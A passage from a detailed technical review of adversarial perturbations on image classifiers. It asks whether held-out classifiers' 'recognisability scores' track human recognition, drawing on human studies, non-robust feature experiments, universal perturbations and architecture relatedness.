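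All six robust observers had high, statistically significant correlations with the human results. Only some of the standard observers had significant correlations, and Tausani and colleagues describe the standard group's agreement with people as mixed. The VGG-16 that scored the perturbations is a standard network, and another standard network might have ranked the attacks differently. A single network's score is therefore less trustworthy than an average over several.

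The difference between robust and standard observers may be less sharp than the significance tests suggest. Tausani's team calculated accuracy separately for each type of picture. If each correlation compares people's nine average accuracies with one network's, it has to exceed 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A standard network with a correlation of 0.6 would fail the test even though its accuracy partly matched people's. A high correlation could also come mainly from the large gap in accuracy between the robust network's pictures and the standard network's, without much agreement on smaller differences.

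The human task also differed from the perturbation test in other ways. Participants saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, which probably lowered their accuracy and may have made them more similar to networks by preventing them from examining it. They also received a green tick or a black cross after each answer and a bonus for each correct one, so they had the information and the incentive to learn how certain classes tended to look. The image generator was trained on natural images, so its pictures look more natural than rescaled perturbations do.

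### Being swayed by a perturbation

Some experiments test whether adversarial perturbations affect people at all. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a layer that imitates the retina to each of several networks, then computed targeted perturbations against all the networks at once. People saw the altered photographs for 60 to 70 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. According to Menn and colleagues, the perturbations reduced human accuracy by about 10%.

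As a control, Elsayed's team flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept its size and texture but moved its parts to the wrong places. The flipped version did much less harm, so the effect depended on the particular pattern and not just on the loss of image quality. The researchers suggest that a very short view leaves the brain too little time for the slower processing that would normally correct the mistake.

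Perturbations can influence people's choices even when viewing time is unlimited. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) let people look for as long as they liked at two altered versions of the same photograph, side by side, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The photograph did not have to contain a cat. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" slightly but consistently more often than the 50% expected by chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

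Perturbations computed on robust networks can have stronger effects on human recognition. Tausani and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and others in which subtle changes of this kind impaired people's ability to recognise objects, and work by Talbot and others in which such changes improved it.

These results make it harder to argue that perturbations consist entirely of patterns that people are insensitive to. But they don't show that people can recognise a perturbation on its own. In Veerabadran's test, both options came from the same photograph, so a very slight difference between them was enough to affect which one people chose. A perturbation could influence a person's choice without the person being able to say what had changed.

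The reverse can happen too. People recognised most of the averaged BIM perturbations after rescaling, but rescaling gives them far more contrast than the perturbation the attack adds to a photograph. Adding a faint negative of a shark to a photograph of a shark slightly reduces the shark's contrast, and a person would still label it correctly.

The attacks also differed. Elsayed's and Veerabadran's teams pushed photographs towards a chosen class, so their experiments are most relevant to the generation effect. The human test of averaged perturbations used untargeted attacks, and people had to name the class of the original photograph.

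### Guessing a machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked whether people can predict a network's mistakes. Their first experiment used 48 synthetic pictures that a network confidently labels as familiar objects, although they don't look like those objects to people. Participants saw each picture with two labels, the network's own and one from another picture in the set, and guessed which one the network had chosen. They were right 74% of the time.

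This sounds close to the 80.7% on averaged perturbations, but a choice between two labels is much easier than a choice among 20. A standard model of such choices allows a rough comparison. Suppose that a person's impression gives each label a random amount of support, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and gives the right label an extra amount $d$. The person picks the label with the most support. With $M$ labels, the probability of being right is

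$$P_M = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^{M-1}\,dx ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve and $\Phi$ is the share of it that lies below $x$. The term $\Phi(x)^{M-1}$ is the probability that all the wrong labels get less support than the right one.

A score of 74% with two labels corresponds to $d \approx 0.9$, which would give about 20% with 20 labels. A score of 80.7% with 20 labels would become about 98% with two. The model is crude because it assumes that all labels are equally easy to confuse, but it suggests that people got much more class information from the averaged perturbations than from Zhou and Firestone's pictures.

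The question was also different, because people had to guess the machine's answer. Someone who sees black and yellow stripes can guess that a machine would answer "school bus" without thinking that the picture looks like a bus. Success at this task shows that people understand some of the features that networks respond to, but not that they see the same objects.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) challenged even the more limited finding. It reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and reported five new experiments. Agreement between people and networks was much weaker and more variable than Zhou and Firestone had reported. It depended on the choice of images and the design of the task, and there was no agreement for some well-known methods of making adversarial images.

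Their criticism applies to any human test of perturbations, including the one with 20 classes. An average can hide that people agree with the network on some pictures and not on others, and poorly chosen wrong answers can make the right one too obvious. A list with more similar classes would be harder for both people and VGG-16.

The three kinds of experiment measure different abilities:

| Ability | What the person sees | The question | Chance |
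|---|---|---|---|
| Being swayed | a photograph with a faint perturbation added | which class is it, or which version looks more like a cat? | 50% with two options |
| Guessing a machine's label | a strange synthetic picture | which label did the machine choose? | 50% with two options |
| Recognising an isolated perturbation | a rescaled perturbation without the photograph | which class does it show? | 5% with 20 options |

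Only the last of these is human recognisability in the sense that the recognisability score is meant to replace.

### What a validation would need

The simplest way to validate the score would be to have people label both the single-model and the averaged ImageNet perturbations from BIM, CW and DeepFool, six conditions in all. Comparing average results between conditions needs far fewer judgements than the 14,400 that Menn and colleagues could not afford.

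The 2,400 judgements collected would have been enough if they had been spread evenly over the six conditions, with 400 for each condition and two for each of its 200 pictures. The standard error of each condition's average score would then be at most 3.5 percentage points, before allowing for differences between people. That is easily precise enough to distinguish a human score of 30% on single-model perturbations from one of 8%.

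Each person should see only one version of each photograph, as in the metamer experiments. Otherwise, someone who has recognised a shark in an averaged perturbation might look for it in the single-model one. With 48 people labelling 50 pictures each, every person could still see eight or nine pictures from each condition.

VGG-16 scored 38% on averaged perturbations from both CW and DeepFool, so testing people on both sets would be a good check on its score. If the score tracks human recognition, people should do about equally well on both. If they scored, for example, 75% on one and 50% on the other, the score would be a poor way to compare attacks, even if it correctly separated averaged perturbations from single-model ones.

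People should also label the original photographs and pictures of noise, the same baselines the classifier needs. Feather and colleagues mixed in 16 very easy pictures and excluded anyone who got more than one of them wrong. This removes careless participants better than dropping the best and worst scores does, because the exclusion doesn't depend on how people do on the pictures under study.

People and classifiers should see identical pictures, or at least label the pictures at both full and half contrast. An "I can't tell" option would separate confident recognition from lucky guesses. Asking some people to name the object before they see the list would show how much the list helps.

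#### Agreement on single pictures

A classifier could rank the six conditions correctly and still be useless for predicting whether people can recognise a particular picture. The difference between single-model and averaged perturbations is large enough to create a correlation between classifier scores and human recognition by itself.

People's answers have to be compared with VGG-16's within each condition, because a difference in difficulty between conditions can produce a correlation on its own. If people score 80.7% on averaged BIM perturbations and 5% on single-model ones, while VGG-16 scores 56% and 5.5%, the averaged perturbations are easier for both. Even if VGG-16's successes are unrelated to people's within each condition, a researcher who pools the two conditions and correlates right and wrong answers picture by picture will find a correlation of about 0.42, due entirely to that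 difference in difficulty.

Cohen's kappa is a common measure for this. It compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often they would be if their successes were unrelated, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

For one person who scores 80.7% and VGG-16 at 56%,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = 0.807 \times 0.56 + 0.193 \times 0.44 \approx 0.54 .$$

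Agreement on 54% of the pictures would thus give a kappa of zero. Kappa can't exceed 0.47, because the person recognises more pictures than VGG-16 does. It would reach 0.47 if VGG-16 succeeded only on pictures that the person also recognised, and the two would then agree on 75.3% of all the pictures. A kappa of 0.4 would therefore be close to the maximum, although it would look mediocre on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

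Comparing VGG-16 with many people is more informative, since some pictures are harder than others. Each picture's human score would be the share of people who labelled it correctly, and this could be correlated with the classifier's probability for the correct class. But a share based on twelve people has a standard error of up to 14 percentage points, which weakens the correlation even if the classifier's probability tracks human accuracy perfectly.

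Researchers can estimate how much by splitting the participants into two random halves and correlating the two sets of human scores. Feather and colleagues did this when they compared metamers with brain measurements. The correlation $r$ between the halves understates the reliability of the whole group, so they corrected it with the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

If the two halves of the group had a correlation of 0.6, the reliability of the full group would be 0.75. VGG-16 always gives the same output for the same picture, so we would expect its correlation with people to be at most about $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$. Relative to that maximum, an observed correlation of 0.8 would be excellent and 0.3 would be poor.

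Collecting enough answers for each picture takes the most effort. To measure how consistently people recognised individual metamers, Feather's team ran a separate experiment with only four conditions so that each picture would get more answers. That experiment compared people only with each other, so it doesn't show whether the metamers that are easy for people are also easy for networks.

A calibrated classifier would be most useful for perturbations that people have not labelled, so researchers have to test the calibration on new cases. They could fit the relationship between VGG-16's scores and people's scores on BIM and CW, then use it to predict people's scores for DeepFool before collecting them. They could also hold out some of the 20 classes. If the predictions were accurate for new attacks but not for new classes, researchers could use the classifier to compare attacks on the same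 classes, but they would still need people to label perturbations for new classes.

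## Class information that classifiers use and people cannot see

If different networks share cues that people cannot see, a held-out classifier can label a picture correctly when every human observer fails. The best-known evidence for such cues comes from networks trained on images whose labels look wrong to people.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether a network can learn real classes from adversarial perturbations. Their experiment has six steps:

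1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a target class $t$ for each training image.
3. Compute a small targeted perturbation that makes the network label the image $t$.
4. Change the image's label to $t$.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. It might contain a photograph of a dog with the label "cat", and nothing visible in the photograph suggests a cat. Yet the new networks learned to classify ordinary photographs:

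| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean images from a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, the visible object is almost useless for predicting the label. With fixed targets, every image of one class gets the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "frog". The visible object then predicts the training label perfectly. But a network that learned only from visible objects would label every clean dog in the test set "frog" and score 0%, so the 43.7% accuracy must come from the perturbations.

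In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from one photograph and adjusted it until an ordinary network's last-stage activations matched those for a second photograph. They labelled the result with the second photograph's class. The images tended to look like the first photograph, but new networks trained on them classified clean images well. This also worked when the new networks had a different architecture from the first, so the images did not merely encode the first network's weights.

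### What "non-robust" means

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 .$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst perturbation from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

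A non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but not the second.

Neither condition depends on what people can see, so a feature that a small perturbation can reverse may still be visible once the perturbation is amplified. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gives the example of an attack that changes a classifier's label from dog to plane. Planes usually appear against the sky, so the attack may make the picture slightly bluer. The tint is too weak to notice in the altered photograph, but a person could easily see it in a rescaled perturbation. Evidence that networks use non-robust features is therefore not necessarily evidence that they use features people cannot see.

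The definition of non-robust features is disputed. Nakkiran considers it vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that gives the same values on all the real data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are really useful. The training results hold either way, because they are direct measurements of accuracy.

### Could the networks be learning from faint objects?

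Menn and colleagues offer a partial explanation of these results that does not rely on features invisible to people. They suggest that the perturbations contain faint but recognisable features of the target class, such as cat features in the image of a dog labelled "cat", and that the new network learns from those.

This is plausible for random targets because the visible dog doesn't help the network predict the label, so even a weak trace of a cat would help. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. This offers some support, since robust features are probably closer to what people see. The figure is a lower bound, so their contribution could be larger.

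Fixed targets are a harder test for Menn and colleagues' explanation. If every dog has the label "frog", the network can get the training labels right by recognising dogs, which are large, clear and complete. The explanation requires the network to learn from a faint frog when a much clearer dog would do just as well. That is possible, because a network may find a faint pattern easy to detect if the pattern is very regular. But then something other than visibility to people makes the pattern easier for the network to use than a complete animal.

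Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment and measured both lessons the network could learn. He shifted each label to the next class on the list, so the accuracy on shifted labels shows how much the network learned from the visible object:

| Limit on the perturbation | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| $L_2$, 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |

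The visible object had more influence than the perturbation under the $L_\infty$ limit and less under the $L_2$ limit. In Ilyas and colleagues' own fixed-target experiment, the perturbation had more influence. So networks learn from both, and which has more influence depends on how the attack works.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes a position between the two accounts. It presents evidence that non-robust features respond to small patterns that usually occur within larger, recognisable ones. Fur texture, for example, is normally part of an animal. If an attack adds the texture without the animal, a network may count it as evidence for "cat". The network would then be using a real property of cats, as Menn and colleagues expect, but a person looking at the perturbation still couldn't name the class.

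### Perturbations that fool only one network

The original training experiment doesn't show that every successful perturbation contains class features. Nakkiran constructed targeted perturbations that fool one network and almost no others. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack and ten more ResNet-18s as a reference group. The attack minimises

$$J_f(x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} J_i(x', y),$$

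where $x'$ is the altered image, $J_f$ is the loss of the attacked network and $J_i$ is the loss of reference network $i$. The first term moves the attacked network towards the target class $t$. The second keeps the reference networks on the true class $y$, which discourages any change that they would also read as evidence for $t$.

Nakkiran then tested the images on a new ResNet-18 that belonged to neither group:

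| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $L_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Non-transferring, $L_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, $L_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Non-transferring, $L_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% |

When he trained networks on the non-transferring images, again with shifted labels, they scored 2.5% and 2.8% on clean images with correct labels. That is well below the 10% expected from guessing, because the networks had learned to predict the class that comes after the visible one. Their accuracy on the shifted labels was 75.9% and 70.8%.

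These low scores don't prove that the perturbations contain no information about the target. The attack's second term also rewards changes that make the original object clearer to the reference networks, which would mislead a new network during training. But the transfer results alone show that an attack can succeed without using anything other networks recognise as the target.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile pattern in the data for an attack to exploit. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could solve this task and withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. A ResNet-18 was trained until it had memorised nearly all of the 10,000 labels. Its predictions changed on almost every test image after changes of only 0.01, because it had memorised the wrong labels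 along with the correct ones.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such perturbations exist, since they had claimed only that non-robust features cause some adversarial examples. They add that Nakkiran's result strengthens the connection between transfer and learning, because new networks fail to learn from the perturbations that don't transfer. They had seen the same relationship across five architectures, where those that learned more from a ResNet-50's perturbations were also easier to fool with that network's adversarial examples.

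If the patterns shared across networks are the ones networks can learn from, averaging perturbations over 270 networks will preserve useful non-robust features as well as recognisable shapes. The 38% scores for averaged CW and DeepFool perturbations could come from either or both.

### How a network can learn from perturbations

A simple classifier shows why training on apparently wrong labels can work. Suppose that there are two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and that a trained linear classifier gives image $x$ the score $w \cdot x$. The most efficient perturbation of length $\epsilon$ towards target $t$ is

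$$\delta = \epsilon\, t\, \frac{w}{\|w\|} .$$

Now train a second classifier by multiplying each altered image by its new label and adding up the results. With $n$ images and random targets, the second classifier's weights are

$$w' = \sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j (x_j + \delta_j) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j x_j + n\epsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|},$$

because $t_j^2 = 1$. The visible images have random signs, so they mostly cancel, and their sum grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. The perturbations all contribute the same pattern, which grows with $n$. With 50,000 images of length 15 and perturbations of length 0.5, the first sum has a typical length of about 3,350 and the second has a length of 25,000. The second classifier therefore ends up almost identical to the first, although each perturbation was only a thirtieth as long as the image it altered.

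The calculation is the same whether $w$ looks like a cat or like static. If a classifier trains successfully on perturbations, they contain a consistent pattern related to the class, but this result doesn't show what the pattern looks like.

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) analyses networks with one hidden layer and assumes that the training images are mutually orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is zero. Under this assumption and some mild further conditions, a network trained on perturbations learns nearly the same boundary between the classes as one trained on ordinary images, except in certain regions.

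They also find that perturbations of only a few pixels can contain enough class features for a network to learn from. A few pixels cannot depict a cat or a truck, so "class features" in this theory need not be anything a person would recognise. It is less clear how well the theory describes ordinary photographs and deep networks, because photographs overlap far more than orthogonal images do.

### Feeding a network the perturbation alone

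In the training experiments, the network always sees the perturbation added to a photograph. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, separated the two. They gave a network the photograph $a$, the perturbation $b$ and their sum $c = a + b$, and recorded the logits for all 1,000 ImageNet classes each time. They then calculated how closely the logits for each part followed those for the sum:

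$$r(L_b, L_c) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_b, L_c)}{\sigma_{L_b}\,\sigma_{L_c}} .$$

A correlation near 1 means that the network responds to the sum much as it does to that part alone.

They first checked the method on 1,000 pairs of photographs added together. In 445 pairs, a VGG19 network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of those cases, the label matched the photograph that had the higher correlation with the sum. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a photograph, the noise had little influence, as expected, and the photograph's correlation with the sum was still 0.91.

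Zhang and colleagues then compared universal adversarial perturbations with ordinary ones. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a network's answers on many images, whereas an ordinary one is computed for a single image. Their targeted universal perturbation, aimed at "sea lion", correlated strongly with the sum of photograph and perturbation, while the photograph's correlation with the sum fell close to zero. The network therefore responded to the perturbation as the object and to the photograph as background noise. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated the photograph, though less strongly.

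Perturbations made for a single image gave the opposite result. Their correlation with the sum was low, like that of random noise, and the photograph kept much of its influence, but the network still misclassified the altered image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a perturbation forms the features of another class only in combination with its photograph.

The gradient helps to explain this. An attack chooses $\delta$ to make $\nabla s_t(x) \cdot \delta$ large, where $s_t$ is the target's score and $x$ is the photograph. Without the photograph, different units in the network are active, so the gradient is different. A change that raises the "sea lion" score on a picture of a house may therefore have no particular effect on a blank background.

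This is another possible reason, besides noise and incomplete features, why VGG-16 scored near chance on single-model perturbations. Part of a perturbation may affect a classifier only when added to the photograph, and then removing the noise wouldn't make that part recognisable. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Menn and colleagues used untargeted attacks, rescaled the perturbations and tested them on a held-out network.

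The near-chance scores are also consistent with the training experiments. A new network trained on thousands of perturbed photographs can learn a weak pattern that recurs across the perturbations, whereas VGG-16 classified each perturbation on its own, without the photograph, and had not been trained on images of that kind.

### Universal perturbations are easier to see but teach less

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, compared targeted universal perturbations with ordinary targeted ones. They computed both kinds on a ResNet-18, using a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes. When enlarged, the universal perturbations contained patterns resembling dog and cat heads, birds, mushrooms and the outlines of cars, while the ordinary ones looked like noise.

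They also tested which parts of a universal perturbation affect the network. They cut out 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels and added each one separately to test images. The patches that most often produced the target label were also the easiest to identify by eye. Shifting an entire ordinary perturbation by more than eight pixels reduced its success rate to chance (10%), whereas universal perturbations still had some effect after shifts of various sizes.

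If recognisable features were also the most useful ones for classification, networks should learn more from universal perturbations. Park and colleagues repeated the random-target training experiment with both kinds and found the reverse:

| Property | Ordinary perturbations | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance when enlarged | noise | recognisable parts of the target class |
| Accuracy of a network trained on them | 74.5% | 23.2% |
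| Transfer to another ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 | higher | lower |

The new networks learned less from the patterns that were easier to see, and those patterns fooled other networks less often. At least for these perturbations, then, usefulness to classifiers can fall as visibility to people rises.

Part of the accuracy gap could arise because many images share the same universal perturbation, while each image has its own ordinary one. A network trained on universal perturbations might therefore learn to detect a few fixed patterns instead of the class in general. Park and colleagues' results for perturbations computed to work on groups of images fit this explanation. Accuracy fell from 74.5% for single images to 57.4% for groups of 8, 34.3% for groups of 16 and 19.1% for groups of 256. The lower transfer rate is harder to explain this way, because it measures how each perturbation affects a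 network that has never trained on it.

The judgement that universal perturbations are easier to recognise comes from the researchers' own inspection and the patch and shift tests, not from a labelling experiment with human participants. But the difference in appearance is large, and Zhang and colleagues' test agrees with the judgement, since only the universal perturbation acts as a feature for the network on its own. The ranking of the two kinds depends on the machine test used. Feeding the network the perturbation alone ranks them as people would, but measuring transfer or training accuracy reverses the order.

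### Unrecognisable images with confident labels

A more direct counterexample would be an image that people can't recognise but classifiers label confidently. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced such images in 2015 by evolving them to raise an ImageNet network's confidence in a chosen class. One method generated regular patterns, and the other produced something like static by changing pixels independently. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) reports that the original median confidence was 88.11% for the patterns but only 21.59% for the static.

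The network can classify the static with as much confidence as the patterns. Gupta and colleagues repeated the 2015 experiment on the same network, AlexNet, with a longer search, and median confidence reached 99.15% for the patterns and 99.91% for the static.

Their own method, SPOOF, is simpler. It starts with a black image, gives one colour value of a random pixel a random new value, and keeps the change only if the network's confidence in the target class rises. After 50,000 attempts per class, the image is still mostly black:

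| Network | Share of pixels changed | Median confidence in the target | Classes for which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.35% | 96.85% | 89.12% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.25% | 98.02% | 96.04% |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.62% | 99.61% | 100% |

The first two are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Gupta and colleagues describe the pictures as unrecognisable but did not test this on participants.

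These images show that a network's confidence is poor evidence that a picture contains a visible object. But each score comes from the network that guided the search, as it does when a network is tested on metamers generated from it. The images are therefore counterexamples only to using that same network to judge whether an object is visible.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, also tested unrecognisable images on a held-out network. His attack changes a photograph greatly while keeping the network's answer correct. It minimises the loss for the true class but keeps the altered image at least a distance $\epsilon_l$ from the original in the $L_2$ norm. At the largest distances, CIFAR-10 photographs turn into coloured noise.

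Borji made the images with a ResNet-18 and tested them on a separately trained VGG-11 and five people. He also added random noise of the same size to the photographs as a control:

| Minimum change ($L_2$) | ResNet-18, altered | VGG-11, altered | VGG-11, random noise | People, altered | People, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 85% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 54% | 88% | 81% |
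| 5 | 100% | 80% | 20% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 64% | 15% | 37% | 44% |
| 16 | 100% | 48.5% | 14.5% | 8% | 5% |

In the last row, the held-out VGG-11 labels nearly half the altered images correctly, while people label about 10% correctly, which is the rate expected from guessing. A researcher who saw only VGG-11's score could easily conclude that people could recognise many of these images.

The human figure is based on only 12 judgements, one of them correct. People could also answer "cannot tell", and did so ten times, whereas VGG-11 always had to choose a class. If they had guessed on those ten, they would have got about one more right and scored roughly 17%. Borji also tested people at a distance of 12, where they scored 9% on 23 judgements. Combining the two distances gives 3 correct answers out of 35, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 22% if the judgements are independent. The gap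 between people and VGG-11 is probably real, even with so few judgements.

The noise control suggests that VGG-11 uses something in the altered images that people don't. At a distance of 8, people found altered and noisy photographs about equally hard to classify, though the sample was small. VGG-11 scored 64% on the altered photographs and 15% on the noisy ones. Some of that difference is because ordinary networks perform poorly on random noise. Some may also come from class features that the attack adds, since it pushes the ResNet-18 towards the correct answer and VGG-11's accuracy rose slightly at a distance of 2.5.

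Each of Borji's images contains the original photograph as well as the perturbation, so VGG-11 may be recognising remnants of the photograph that people can no longer make out. Either way, its correct answers don't show that a person could recognise the image.

The result did not hold for larger photographs. Borji altered images from ten ImageNet classes with a ResNet-152 as the source, and that network again labelled all of them correctly. A VGG-16 gave the original label to only 10% to 13% of the images at a distance of 30, 1% at 60 and none at 100. CLIP, a model trained to match images with written descriptions, chose the right class for 33% of the images at a distance of 100, against 10% for guessing. At that distance, the recognisability score would therefore be zero with VGG-16 as the held-out classifier and more than three times chance with CLIP.

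## When the held-out classifier shares training data or architecture

A classifier is held out if it takes no part in computing the perturbations, even if it learned from the same photographs and labels as the source models and has nearly the same design. The attack never uses the classifier's gradients, so the perturbations aren't tailored to it. But networks trained on the same images can independently learn the same cues, including non-robust features that people can't see.

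Leaving a classifier out of the attack does not make its answers independent of the source models. Held-out images are a fair test because researchers set them aside at random, but nobody chooses held-out classifiers at random from all possible observers.

### How closely the networks are related

The held-out classifier is most closely related to the source models in the MNIST experiment. Menn and colleagues trained 101 networks with the same VGG architecture, varying only the random starting weights. They used 100 as source models and the last as the held-out classifier.

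Averaging perturbations over the hundred networks keeps the features that networks of this design tend to learn from handwritten digits, and the held-out network has very probably learned them too. Its score of 57% on averaged BIM perturbations could therefore come from visible strokes or from a pattern that only VGG networks trained on MNIST respond to. Menn and colleagues observed that digit shapes are visible in these pictures, which favours the first explanation, but the score adds little further evidence for it.

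For ImageNet, all 274 networks came from PyTorchCV, a public collection of trained networks, but the paper doesn't name them. *Image classification models for PyTorch*, the page for an early version of the collection on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists eight VGG networks trained on ImageNet. The PyPI page for a sister collection, *Image classification and segmentation models for Gluon*, lists twelve. These networks have 11, 13, 16 or 19 layers, and some use batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signal inside the network. VGG-16 therefore has seven relatives on the first list and eleven on the second, and many of them were probably source models.

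The longer list shows large differences between the four held-out ImageNet classifiers:

| Held-out classifier | Close relatives on the longer list |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 11 other VGG networks |
| ResNet-50 | 18 other ResNets and 21 PreResNets, which apply the same operations in a different order |
| DenseNet-121 | 3 other DenseNets and 2 variants with a different kind of normalisation |
| BN-Inception | no other version, but 3 later Inception networks |

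Some of these related models are nearly identical. ResNet-50b has the same number of weights as ResNet-50 and differs only in where it reduces the resolution. BN-Inception is the least closely related of the four, so its recognisability score would be especially useful, but Menn and colleagues report ImageNet scores only for VGG-16.

The networks on the ImageNet lists also learned to tell apart the same 1,000 classes, and nearly all take input normalised in the same way. According to a copy of the project's description at Ecosyste.ms, the repository is for studying convolutional networks, and its author wrote most of the models in one software framework before porting them to others. Its table of classification models contains no vision transformer, so the held-out classifiers and the source models were probably all convolutional.

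CIFAR-10 has a similar problem. Menn and colleagues used all 70 networks available to them in the collection, and the longer list gives an idea of the mixture. Of its 90 CIFAR-10 networks, 78 belong to families that use residual connections, shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. So do three of the four held-out classifiers (ResNet-56, DIA-ResNet-164 and PyramidNet-110). The list also contains PyramidNet-110 in three widths, so the source models may have included two near-copies of that classifier.

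The images themselves were probably new to the networks. Menn and colleagues took them from ImageNet's validation set and the CIFAR-10 and MNIST test sets, which networks don't normally train on. According to PyPI, however, the CIFAR-10 test images were also used for validation, so they may have influenced decisions about training, such as when to stop.

### Could VGG relatives explain VGG-16's score?

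Eleven of the 270 source models, about 4%, are relatives of VGG-16, so a pattern that only VGG networks produce would keep about 4% of its strength in the average. If the noise in all 2,700 perturbations were independent, averaging would reduce it to about 2% of its original strength. A VGG pattern that started out as strong as the noise would then be about twice as strong as the remaining noise, and VGG-16 might well respond to it.

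If the researchers saved the individual perturbations, they could test this without running new attacks by leaving out those from the VGG networks, recomputing the averages and scoring them again with VGG-16. If the score stayed near 56%, patterns peculiar to the VGG family could not explain it. The same method would work for ResNet-50, though it would mean leaving out many more source models.

Leaving out an architecture family doesn't remove what all the networks learned from ImageNet. That shared part could be much larger than the part specific to that family, since every source model contributes to it and averaging preserves it in full.

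### Transfer between related networks

How well adversarial examples transfer between two networks is a rough measure of how much the networks share. Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that untargeted examples transferred easily between large ImageNet networks. Targeted examples almost never produced the target label on another network, although attacking several networks together helped. Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, linked transfer to how similar the two networks' gradients are, how vulnerable the second network is, and how complex the source network is. Examples can therefore transfer well to a fragile network even if it isn't closely related to the source.

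The attack results from Menn and colleagues show both influences. Their single-model perturbations came from ResNet-50. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when they added perturbations of equal size to the photographs:

| Classifier | BIM, single-model | CW, single-model | DeepFool, single-model | BIM, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 25.0 | 6.0 | 17.0 | 73.0 |
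| BN-Inception | 17.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 65.0 |
| VGG-16 | 11.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 66.5 |

For all three attacks, ResNet-50's perturbations reduced accuracy the most on DenseNet-121 and the least on VGG-16. This fits the networks' designs, since ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 both have shortcuts that carry a signal past some of the layers, and VGG-16 has none. Differences in general fragility are unlikely to be the main reason, because the averaged BIM perturbations reduced accuracy by similar amounts on all three networks. The evidence is only suggestive, however, because it comes from one source model, three other networks and the same 200 photographs each time.

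The order also affects how to interpret the near-chance single-model recognisability scores. VGG-16 appears to share less with ResNet-50 than DenseNet-121 does, so DenseNet-121 might have labelled some of the rescaled perturbations correctly by using cues common to networks with shortcut connections. Scoring the perturbations with both VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 would show whether relatedness can raise a recognisability score when the pictures look like noise.

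More recent evidence comes from model metamers. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) made each metamer with a group of networks instead of one, switching to the next network every ten steps. One group had four convolutional networks (ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18) and another had four vision transformers. They also made groups from robust versions of both kinds.

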